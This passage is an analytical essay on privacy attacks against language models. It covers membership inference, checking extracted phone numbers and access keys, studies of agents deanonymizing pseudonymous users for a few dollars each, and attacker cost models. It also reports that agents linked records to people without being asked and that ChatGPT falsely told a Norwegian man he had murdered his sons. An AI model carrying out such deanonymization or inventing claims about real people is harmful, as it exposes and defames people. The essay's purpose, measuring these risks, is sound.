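Attackers vary widely in how much of the model they can see. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a test that reads the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, and reports that it does significantly better than tests based on the model's confidence. An outsider can use this test only if the developer has released the model's internal workings.

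Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only the text a service returns. Their test gives the model the first half of a document, collects 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how much of the true second half appears in them. On books, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.93. Here too, however, the members were older than the non-members, which were published after 2023. The members were also famous, so the scores may partly reflect age and fame rather than membership.

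Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o, released in 2024, resist the test better, but whether their figures support this depends on the benchmark. One of their datasets compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. A harder one pairs an old version of each article with a recent version.

| Model | Different articles, old and new | Old and new versions of the same article |
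|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |

In the comparison of different articles, GPT-4o looks far more exposed than GPT-3.5. This is probably just because it has learned more about the world up to 2023, which helps it continue an old article but not one about events in 2024. In the comparison of two versions of the same article, GPT-4o looks slightly safer, but all the scores are so close to chance that the ranking of the models means little. An attacker could therefore conclude that the test works well on GPT-4o or that it is hardly worth running, depending on which set of scores they saw.

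### The model that nobody outside can train

Better benchmarks would help researchers compare tests, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that they would still not tell an outsider how far to trust a result on a commercial model. Their example is a writer or newspaper trying to convince a judge that a company trained on its work. The claimant has to show that the test would rarely flag the work as training data if the company had not used it. Measuring this directly would require retraining the same model many times without the work. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the training anyway.

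Claimants therefore look for substitutes, most commonly by running the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen. Apart from the problem of dates, this can fail because a model may behave oddly on one particular text. Suppose that models that never saw a certain article have a very low loss on it half the time and an ordinary loss otherwise, depending on luck in training. A claimant who treats a low loss as proof would wrongly conclude that half of these models were trained on the article. But if the model being tested has an ordinary loss on all 1,000 comparison articles, the claimant will measure a false positive rate of zero.

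Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date removes most of the difference in wording. But it limits the claimant to texts from those few weeks, and the company may have last collected that kind of text a year earlier, so none of them would be in the training data.

Another proposal is to compare a published work with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object with a hypothetical example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A company removes every copy of the books from its training data but keeps the reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, although it was not trained on the books.

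### Planted strings and long recitations

Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of evidence that avoid the missing model. One is a random string that the owner planted before publication. Say that a news site adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article, in a place where no human reader will notice and copy it. A model that never trained on the article has no reason to prefer that identifier to any other. If the claimant ranks all the possible identifiers by the model's loss, the planted one is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so

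false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible identifiers and k is the lowest rank that the claimant will accept. Finding the planted identifier in first place would happen by chance once in a billion times. The bound holds for any model, however its developer trained it, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of a text, works on a similar principle.

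The other exception is long verbatim output. If a claimant tries P prompts and each could plausibly lead to U continuations, all about equally likely, the chance that a model prints the claimant's text without having seen it is at most roughly P / U. A 50-token passage with two plausible choices at each step has 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, about 10¹⁵, so even after 1,000 prompts the chance is at most about one in a trillion. A phone number is much weaker evidence. If the area code and exchange are easy to guess, only 10,000 endings remain, and after 100 prompts the bound is one in 100.

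Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and there are sometimes fewer than it appears. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, reports an experiment in which researchers collected texts that a model could complete word for word, deleted those exact texts from the training data and retrained the model. The new model still completed about 40% of them. These texts had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or were easy to predict, like a list that runs "Part I, Part II, Part III". When the researchers deleted everything that shared even a five-token sequence with the texts, the model completed only about 1%. Liu still regards a verbatim completion as strong evidence that the model trained on the text or something very close to it.

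### What a claimant needs and what an attacker needs

A claimant has one work and must show that the risk of a mistake about that work is small. An attacker with 10,000 candidates can be wrong about any of them if enough of the others are right. Suppose the model's behavior makes one unseen record in 50 look like training data. The claimant may own such a record and never find out, but for the attacker these records only add two percentage points to the false positive rate. The attacker only needs to know that rate as an average over many records for the one model under attack. Running the test on other unseen records, which Zhang and colleagues reject as proof, would measure this average quite well if those records resembled the attacker's false candidates.

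Such records are still hard to find, as the date-sorted benchmarks showed. The attacker may also not know what kinds of mistakes the list contains, since some invented phone numbers are random digits and others differ only slightly from real ones.

The Harry Potter problem, that a model may have learned the same information from another source, hurts a claimant much more than a fraudster. If a model learned a woman's phone number from a copy of her email on another website, a lawsuit about the original email may fail, but a fraudster still has her real number. The problem does affect a snoop who wants to know whether a neighbour's record was in a clinic's data. Membership is the secret in that case, and a model that learned similar facts elsewhere can mislead the snoop as easily as a judge.

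The bound for planted strings doesn't apply to candidates that an attacker got from the model. It requires that someone chose the string without regard to the probability the model assigns it. Models tend to print strings to which they assign high probability, so a number the model has just printed is likely to rank high even if it wasn't in the training data.

Being able to check some candidates by other means helps the attacker most. Zhang and colleagues themselves exempt extraction attacks from their argument. They note that a membership score used to filter generated text needs only a reasonably low false positive rate, because a more demanding check follows. In the earlier example with 100 real candidates among 10,000, the test left a list on which about one in 13 was real. If the test's false positive rate were 10% rather than the 5% the attacker assumed, about one in 25 would be real.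 Without the test, the attacker would have to check about 100 candidates to find each real one.

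## Can outside sources confirm a candidate cheaply?

In the earlier worked example, a membership test cut 10,000 candidates to 536, 41 of them real. To find the 41, the attacker has to look outside the model, for instance by searching the web, calling a number or testing whether a key works. Ruggles expected this work to exhaust a private investigator. Agents, which are language models that can run web searches and decide what to look up next, now do part of it for a few dollars per person.

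### What each check proves

Suppose the chatbot that signed an email "Ruth Calloway, 555-0142" also writes that she is 52, lives in Dayton and has type 2 diabetes.

A public record, such as a property register, can show that a Ruth Calloway of about that age lives in Dayton. This only weakly supports the rest of the candidate, because models tend to invent plausible names, which usually belong to real people.

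A second source can show that a detail is true. If the model gives 555-0142 as someone's phone number and a staff directory lists the same number, the model is very unlikely to have invented it, because seven random digits would match about one time in ten million. But the model may have learned the number from that directory. If so, the match shows only that the model copied it correctly, and any mistake in the directory would go unnoticed.

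The service that issued an access key either accepts or refuses it, so no other source is needed to confirm it. The response shows whether the key currently works, but not who owns it or what it opens.

None of these checks reaches the diabetes. Ruth Calloway and her clinic know about it, and neither has a reason to tell a stranger.

Finding a candidate's name and number together is much stronger evidence than finding the name alone. A candidate on the filtered list has odds of about 1 to 12 of being real. If 90% of real candidates and 60% of invented ones pass a search for the name alone, passing multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the candidate is still only 11% likely to be real. If 80% of real candidates and one in 1,000 invented ones pass a search for the name and number together, passing multiplies the odds by 800, and the candidate is about 98% likely to be real.

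### The price of putting a name to a profile

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of what automated confirmation costs. The researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles. An agent then had to identify the person from the summary.

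It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

Results were more mixed for two smaller groups from Reddit. Among 25 people who posted on academic forums, the agent identified 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Among 36 who had asked for comments on their résumés, it identified 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The second group mostly discussed ordinary software work, which left the agent little to search for.

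Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and may have written more about themselves than a careful user would. The researchers expect the share of people identified to fall in real use, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even then, precision would fall. The agent guessed wrongly for about 7.4% of its targets. If it correctly identified only 10% of a more guarded group and made wrong guesses at the same rate, its precision would be about 57%.

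At these prices, an attacker could check all 536 accepted candidates from the worked example for $536 to $2,144, or $13 to $52 for each of the 41 real ones. Checking the original 10,000 candidates would cost $100 to $400 for each of the 100 real ones. These figures probably overestimate the cost of checking phone numbers, because searching for a name and a number is easier than working out who wrote a set of posts.

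Cheap checks would also make Abowd's idea of testing a sample practical for model-generated text. For a few hundred dollars, an attacker could have an agent check 100 randomly chosen candidates and use the results to set a cut-off. The agent would mislabel some candidates, but its labels would be far better than guesses.

Agents also do better than older software on data that researchers have long known to be vulnerable. Netflix once released customers' film ratings without their names for a public contest, and researchers matched some of the ratings to public film reviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the version of this task with the fewest ratings. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to people during ordinary tasks without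 being asked to identify anyone.

### How the attack decides which matches to trust

The Hacker News agent gave a single answer for each person, so the researchers couldn't make it more or less cautious. They built a larger test with a fixed list of possible answers, where the task was to find which of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts belonged to the person behind each of 987 LinkedIn profiles.

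The simplest version turned every profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked the account with the closest list. A fuller version had a language model choose one account, or none, from the 100 closest. A stronger model then compared the chosen account with the LinkedIn profile and gave a confidence score. The researchers accepted only matches that scored above a cut-off, which they set so that 90% or 99% of the accepted matches were right.

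| Method | People correctly matched at 90% precision | People correctly matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Method from the Netflix attack, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Closest profile only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning and verification, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning and verification, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, reasoning and verification raised the number of people matched from about 43 to about 445, including four or five wrong matches. The added steps used the same two profiles and no new source, and helped mainly by separating good matches from near misses. The closest-profile version's only measure of confidence was the gap between the best and second-best accounts, which was a poor guide when the attacker could tolerate very few errors.

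Lermen and colleagues tried a second way of measuring confidence, on Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They showed a model two proposed matches at a time and asked which was more plausible. After 15 rounds, they rated each match from the results, much as chess players are rated from their games. At 99% precision, this method raised the share of users matched from 20.3% to 38.4%.

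The tournament did not always help. On a set of film discussions, it found 0.7% of users at 99% precision, while the model's own confidence scores found 3.1%. The model that ran the tournament was weaker than the one that gave the scores, which may explain the difference. The tournament also needs many targets to compare with one another, so it would not help a stalker interested in one person.

Neither method produces a calibrated score by itself. The researchers used known correct answers to find the cut-off that gave 99% precision. Those answers came from people who had publicly linked their own accounts, so an outsider could assemble a similar set, whereas someone testing membership in a commercial model's training data has no such source. The outsider's remaining difficulty is that people who link their accounts differ from people who don't.

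### When most targets have no match

Each of the 987 LinkedIn profiles had a matching Hacker News account in the list, but a real attacker's targets often would not. Some people have no second account, and someone a chatbot invented has no accounts at all. Any match the attack returns for such a target is wrong.

Lermen and colleagues adapted the formula for precision to cover this case:

precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

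Here π is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, the attack identifies a share t correctly and matches a share m to the wrong account. Among targets without a match, f is the share for whom the attack names somebody anyway.

As with membership tests, precision falls as true matches become rarer. To keep precision at 90%, the attacker has to raise the cut-off and accept fewer matches.

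The researchers measured the three rates on 5,000 split Reddit profiles that had a match and 5,000 that did not, then calculated results for different values of π. As π decreased, the share of people found at 90% precision fell at first and then levelled off at about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They call this surprising and conclude that the attack would still find a few identifiable people in a group where almost nobody can be identified.

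The 9% figure is less reliable than it looks because the test used only 5,000 unmatched profiles. A single false match would make f equal to 0.02%, which would push precision below 5% when one target in 10,000 has a match. The attack can therefore have reached 90% precision only at a cut-off where it made no false matches, and the formula then takes f to be exactly zero. The LiRA study had the same problem when its measured false positive rate was zero.

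Zero mistakes in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, the attack would keep 90% precision only if at least about 6% of targets had a match. If only one target in 10,000 had a match, precision could be as low as 1.5%. The attack still ranked about 450 people (the 9%) above every profile without a match, which is strong evidence that some matches are unmistakable. But this doesn't show how well the attack would do on a list made up almost entirely of invented people, and the researchers note that the estimate varies a lot when matches are rare.

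Larger pools of accounts also make the attack harder, but only gradually. With reasoning, the share of LinkedIn users matched at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 possible accounts to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

### Confident answers and wrong names

Agents can say in words how sure they are, which lets an attacker filter their answers without extra work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this filter on 822 invented interviews about people's work, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken part in a question-and-answer forum on Reddit under their own name. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers, blocked search results from the forum itself, and asked 15 combinations of model and settings to name the person. The five best combinations named 47% to 48% of the people, in an average of 41 to 258 seconds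 each.

Each configuration could propose several names per interview, so most of the names were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right. Among names the model marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

An attacker cannot carry the confidence filter over from one model to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's names were right 97% of the time at very high confidence but only 44% of the time at high confidence. For the six strongest configurations, the gap was only 7 to 22 percentage points. An attacker could find out whether a model's gap is large or small by testing it on people whose names they already know.

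Wen and Li also ran four of the models without web search. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, then named people with high confidence in 12% of the interviews instead of 39%, but these names were still right more than 93% of the time. In about half of the cases that Kimi K3 got right with search, the person's name appeared in one of its queries no later than in any search result. The name had come from its training, and the search confirmed it. Without search, the model still named 81% of the people in those cases correctly.

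DeepSeek-V4 Flash, by contrast, marked 61% of its names as high confidence without search, up from 15% with it. The names it rated most confidently were right only 55% of the time, down from 99%. An attacker who had tested that model with search and then used it without it would have trusted its answers far too much.

When the right person's name had appeared in the search results but the model settled on a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. In those cases the interviewee stays anonymous, but the attacker's attention goes to a stranger, much as Fernando got calls meant for a pharmacy.

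Results on real interviews are harder to judge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published redacted transcripts of interviews with people about how they use AI at work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11. The researchers rejected two of these because the transcripts contradicted them, and judged the other nine correct. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches that survived several rounds of checking.

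Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the nine or the 43 matches are correct. The researchers checked whether each person's public record fitted the transcript, but the agent had found that person by searching for someone who fitted it. Unless the check uses clues that the search did not, the wrong person with a similar career would pass both. Wen and Li did not publish their matches, partly because a wrong one could implicate an unrelated person.

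### One check settles whether a key works

Credentials are much easier to confirm. Software uses an access key to identify itself to a service such as a cloud host or a payment company, and the service has to tell valid keys from invalid ones to operate. The published studies differ mostly in how few keys the researchers were willing to test.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) studied Copilot, GitHub's code-suggestion tool. The researchers collected 2,702 suggestions that looked like genuine secrets and found 200 of them in public code on GitHub. A match there shows that a string existed, but not that it works. They tested only three types of key, all for sandboxes, which are practice versions of a service with no real money or customers, and checked only whether the service accepted the key. Two keys worked, but both were examples from the payment company Stripe's own documentation,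 so they exposed nobody even though they passed the strictest check available.

In *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) describes a search by his company, Truffle Security, which makes a tool that scans for leaked keys. The company searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of 2.67 billion web pages that many developers use for training. It counted a secret only if the service accepted it, which left 11,908 working secrets of 219 types. Far more strings merely looked like secrets. About 63% of the working secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Models memorize repeated text more readily, so the repeated keys are the ones a model is most likely to reproduce, although Leon did not test whether any model does. The company worked with the most affected services to revoke several thousand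 keys.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how few strings that look like keys actually work. The researchers scanned about ten million websites and found about two million candidate keys for 14 services, of which 1,748 worked, a base rate of 0.09%. Nearly all the false candidates came from one service whose older keys have no distinctive form.

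| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| Amazon's cloud service | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |

Of the candidates for the 12 services other than GitHub and Cloudflare, 21% worked. For services with a recognizable key format, such as Stripe and OpenAI, most of the rejected candidates were well-formed keys that their owners had already cancelled or replaced, so a rejection doesn't show that a key was invented.

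A base rate of 0.09% would make any of the membership tests in the last section useless, but it matters little here because each check is automatic and produces almost no false positives. Demir and colleagues reviewed every request beforehand to ensure that it could not change or expose data, and recorded only whether the service accepted the key. Their scanner had detected 557 types of credential, but they tested only those of 14 services. An attacker would not follow these limits, but services could still block repeated checks. Three seem to have blocked Demir and colleagues' address when they re-checked their keys every day.

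### How long leaked keys keep working

A model's training data is often a year or more old, so a memorized key helps an attacker only if the owner has not cancelled it. Many owners don't cancel their keys. Demir and colleagues traced the working keys through older copies of the same websites and found that they had been public for 12 months on average, and for up to five years.

They then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of publicly visible keys fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Some owners seem to have thought that deleting a key from a page was enough, though old copies of the page survive in archives and training data. About six months after the first emails, 660 keys still worked.

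GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, tracked a set of keys for longer in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It retested secrets from public code that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. At that pace, owners cancel only about one in 12 of the remaining keys each year. A model trained on code from 2022 could therefore still reproduce working keys.

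Some secrets cannot be checked automatically. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million that its tools cannot validate, and rates 17,000 of them critical and another 80,000 high risk. Passwords for a company's internal database are typical, since a password alone may not reveal which system it opens. A security team that dealt only with secrets it could validate would miss 46% of the critical ones. About a tenth of working secrets open little of value, so the check also doesn't measure harm.

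An attacker can sometimes check a candidate against a public record instead of the service. Websites prove their identity with a private key and a matching certificate, and public logs list the certificates. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with these logs and matched 4.5% of them to a trusted certificate. About 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. This check requires no contact with the website, so its owner would have no sign of it.

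### From keys to diagnoses

Ranked roughly from cheap to costly, the kinds of data compare as follows. Only the costs of naming a person come from measurements.

| Candidate | Cheapest outside check | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Access key for a service with an automatic check | One request | Who owns it and what it opens |
| Public account or profile | A look at the page | Who runs it |
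| Name with a work phone number or email address | A search for a second source | Whether the detail is current |
| Name behind a pseudonym | An agent's search, at $1 to $4 | Whether a similar person is the true match |
| Password with no known owner | Working out what it belongs to | Whether it ever worked |
| Diagnosis or other private fact | The person, their clinic, or a leak from either | Whether it is true at all |

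Agents have changed the fourth row of the table most. Until recently, finding out who was behind a pseudonym usually took a skilled person's time, so only valuable targets were at much risk. Agents are also getting better at this quickly. On 143 of Wen and Li's interviews where at least one attacker had identified the person, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%.

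Agents have not made diagnoses easy to confirm, at least directly. An agent could establish that Ruth Calloway exists, is 52 and lives in Dayton, but this would make her diabetes diagnosis more believable only if the model had taken her name, age, city and diagnosis from one record. If the model had combined her details with someone else's illness, as GPT-2 combined two unrelated crimes in its false news story, the agent's findings would make a false claim look better supported than it was.

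The indirect routes are more worrying. People often write about their illnesses under a pseudonym because they expect nobody to connect the posts with them. If an agent can link Ruth Calloway's name to an account on a diabetes forum, her own posts become the second source. Neither Lermen and colleagues nor Wen and Li measured how often this would work for medical facts, but the LinkedIn experiment did test linking a known person to a pseudonymous account.

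A working key can also remove the need for a second source, because an attacker who could use it to read records would get them directly from the original system. Demir and colleagues found one key belonging to a statewide school safety system that holds threat assessments of pupils, and another belonging to a platform that manages police and court records.

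## When is an unconfirmed candidate enough to act on?

An agent's search may cost only a few dollars, but an attacker has no reason to pay for it if acting on a false candidate costs less. Whether to act depends on the chance p that the candidate is real, the gain G if it is, the loss L if it is not, and the cost c of acting either way. Acting pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L + c

Solving for p gives the lowest chance worth acting on:

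p > (L + c) / (G + L)

### Two frauds with equally bad lists

Suppose, using invented figures, that two attackers each hold 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. The first has email addresses and sends a fraudulent message to all of them. One real recipient in 2,000 loses $1,000, so a real address is worth 50 cents on average, and a false one costs only what it takes to send the message. The second has names with phone numbers and plans an elaborate fraud against each person in turn. A wrong number may lead a stranger to call the police, a risk this attacker prices at $10,000.

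| | Mass email | Fraud against one person |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the candidate is real | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Loss if it is false | $0 | $10,000 |
| Cost of acting | $0.001 | $500 |
| Lowest chance worth acting on | 0.2% | 70% |
| Average result with 1% real | gain of $0.004 | loss of $10,350 |
| Average result with 8% real, after the membership test | gain of $0.04 | loss of about $9,350 |

The emailer makes a $40 profit by writing to all 10,000 addresses. If they first ran the membership test described earlier, the list would shrink to 536 addresses, but the profit would fall to $20 because the test discards 59 of the 100 real ones.

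The emailer also doesn't need to know the base rate. In the Enron experiment it ranged from 0.3% to 7.5% across three models, always above the emailer's 0.2% threshold. However, many Enron mailboxes closed long ago, which could push the lowest figure below the threshold. After the membership test, precision ranged from 2% to 40%, which is too low for the phone fraudster to act on, whichever model the list came from. Not knowing the base rate matters only when its plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

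### When a check is worth its price

Checking a candidate can help only if the result might change what the attacker does. A check can save the emailer at most a tenth of a cent, the cost of a wasted message.

The phone fraudster would not act at all without a check, so its value is what the attacker earns from the candidates that pass. If a check passes a share t of real candidates and a share f of false ones, it is worth

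p × t × (G − c) − (1 − p) × f × (L + c)

for each candidate, before subtracting its price. Take the earlier search for a name and number together, which passed 80% of real candidates and one in 1,000 invented ones. On the list of 536 it is worth about $266 per candidate, far more than the $1 to $4 that an agent's search cost.

The same search is worth about $26 per candidate on the full list of 10,000. At $4 a search, checking everyone finds 80 real numbers and earns about $216,000, while checking only the 536 finds 33 and earns about $140,000. Filtering by the model's own scores is more profitable only when a check costs more than about $12. An attacker with cheap outside checks can therefore do without membership tests, so the unreliability of those tests may not be an obstacle.

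But an attacker can't check a candidate diagnosis this way, so its chance of being real stays near 8%. An attacker who needs a 70% chance should not act on it.

### Why a fraudster might want fewer replies

This way of reasoning comes from the economics of fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, observed that false positives trouble attackers as much as they trouble security software. In his model, attacking everyone pays only if

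d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would yield money, C is the whole cost of a failed attempt, and G is the gain from a successful one after costs. If one person in 100 would pay, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost of a failure.

When attacking everyone doesn't pay, the attacker should rank people by how promising they look and stop when the next one is no longer worth the cost. Herley worked this out for a score that ranks a real prospect above a poor one 90% of the time, with a gain nine times the cost of a failure. If 10% of people are real prospects, the attacker should attack 82% of those prospects. If 1% are, the attacker should attack only 34% of them. The number of victims therefore falls by a factor of 24 when prospects become ten times rarer, because the attacker also has to be choosier.

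"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an absurd story about West African millions saves scammers work. Sending the first email takes little effort, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes much more. The story puts off people who would otherwise have seen through the fraud later, after the scammer had spent hours on them. A more believable email would bring more replies but less profit.

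Herley also explains why attackers may avoid opportunities that look profitable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. After spending $20,000 on 1,000 attempts, the attacker still has a 37% chance of having found no victims, and wouldn't know whether the 1,000 failures came from a bad plan or bad luck. Overconfidence makes this worse. In one of his examples, the attacker believes that victims are ten times as common as they are, that each is worth five times as much, and that the score is 99% reliable when it is 90% reliable. The return is then nearly 7,000 times smaller than expected. An attacker with a list of extracted text could easily overestimate both how common victims are and how reliable the score is.

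His argument is strongest when victims are very rare. The attacker then needs an extremely accurate score but doesn't have the many examples of past victims needed to build one.

Results since 2012 weaken that last step. Cheap agent searches like those of Lermen and colleagues let an attacker get labelled examples without defrauding anyone first. The cost of a failed attempt is probably falling too, because language models can handle much of the correspondence that scammers used to do themselves. If a success is worth $2,000 and a failure costs $20, the attacker needs about one real prospect in 100 to break even. If a failure costs $2, one in 1,000 is enough. However, Lermen and colleagues measured searches, and a successful search doesn't guarantee a successful fraud.

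The leaked access keys fit a different part of Herley's account. He treats spam as the case where attackers can tolerate any number of failures because they lose almost nothing on each one. An attacker who automatically checks a key that doesn't work loses about as little.

### When somebody else pays for the mistake

The decision rule counts only the losses to whoever acts. Herley suggests that mass attacks such as spam may do far more harm to the people who never pay than the attacker earns from those who do. A false statement about a real person can do nearly all its harm to someone who had no part in the decision.

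noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a sentence of 21 years. None of it had happened, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim, the town in the story, and he does have three sons. The complaint adds that the age gap was close to the real one.

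ChatGPT may have learned Holmen's home city and number of children in training, or it may have guessed them correctly, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many families have three children. The difference hardly matters to Holmen, who said, "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

The true details do harm because they look like confirmation. Suppose a neighbour gives the story a one in ten chance of being true, then checks the town and the number of sons and finds both correct. If the neighbour assumes that an invented story would get both right one time in 100, the story now looks 92% likely to be true. But if invented stories about real people get such details right half the time, the correct figure is 18%. Most readers don't know which assumption fits a chatbot.

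A web search can mislead in the same way. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT confused a long-serving court reporter with the cases he wrote about and called him a criminal. A search for his name and the crimes would have returned many pages containing both.

People who come across such an output may act on it even if they barely believe it. An employer with 50 suitable applicants loses little by rejecting one of them. If the employer puts the harm of hiring a violent person at $100,000 and the cost of passing over a good applicant at $500, the threshold for rejection is a 0.5% chance that the story is true, so an employer who thinks it is 99% likely to be false will still choose somebody else. An employer could also reject Ruth Calloway over a rumour that she has diabetes, whether or not it is true. Extortion doesn't always need a true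 secret. Holmen knew the story about him was false but still feared it would spread in his home town.

noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending about 20 months after it was filed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case in 2025. noyb wants the regulator to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and adjust the model. OpenAI said the story came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. heise online reports that the chatbot no longer repeats it, which noyb attributes to its use of web search.

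The legal basis is also uncertain. The complaint relies on the duty in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to keep personal data accurate, which applies only if a made-up story counts as personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), the privacy specialists Per Meyerdierks and Marek Jansen say this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen appears factual because it includes dates, ages and a prison term.

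### When the attacker already knows most of it

The gain in the decision rule should include only what the output adds to what the attacker already had. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's output adds for medical records. They used EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of hospital records without names, so the researchers could compare its output with the real records.

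Researchers took part of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to the sensitive condition, and had the model generate many continuations. They counted the model as predicting the sensitive diagnosis if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| What the attacker supplies | Substance abuse: precision | Substance abuse: recall | Mental health: precision | Mental health: recall |
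|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | no predictions | 0% | no predictions | 0% |
| First 10 codes | 47% | 2.3% | 89% | 0.4% |
| First 20 codes | 59% | 2.4% | 73% | 0.7% |
| First 50 codes | 58% | 8.4% | 72% | 11.4% |

About 6% to 7% of patients had a diagnosis in each category, so a patient predicted to have one was roughly seven to 15 times as likely to have it as an average patient. The 89% figure is based on fewer than ten patients. But someone who knew only a patient's age learned nothing, and even knowing 50 codes exposed only about one in ten affected patients.

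Many of the correct predictions were probably ordinary medical reasoning. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might have. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else, and 31% of the continuations mentioned alcohol abuse. To distinguish memorization from inference, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. In the two cases they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for patients of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. But a model that had memorized the patient's sequence of codes might also give the same answer after a change of age, so the test doesn't rule out memorization.

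The membership test, run on much longer stretches of each record, showed no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. So even an attacker who had most of a patient's record could not have used this test to learn whether that patient was in the training data.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that "there is very little risk of harm" if an attacker has to supply the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to get anything out, since someone with that much of the file hardly needs the model. The same applies to the Enron phone numbers that small models completed so well, because the researchers had supplied the text of the email up to the number.

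I would expect her argument to hold for strangers and to fail for some people with partial files.

An insurer, an employer with a sick note, or a thief with one laboratory's stolen database may hold ten of a patient's codes but lack the diagnosis that another clinic recorded. Such files are not rare, since MIT News cites 747 breaches of health information in the United States in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. If a doctor, or a model trained without the patient's record, would guess the same diagnosis from the same ten codes, memorization has added nothing for these attackers.

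Patients with rare conditions need to be assessed separately, because a single unusual code may be enough to identify them. When Tonekaboni and colleagues supplied an age and a code that only one patient in the training data had, they found two worrying cases, involving sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Those codes already point strongly to the sensitive categories, so the cases do not prove that the model memorized anyone.

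### What European regulators count as likely

European law also considers what an attacker already has and what it would take to get the rest. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify a person in them using any of "the means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

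The Board concluded that regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract that person's data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The GDPR does not cover the operation of an anonymous model itself.

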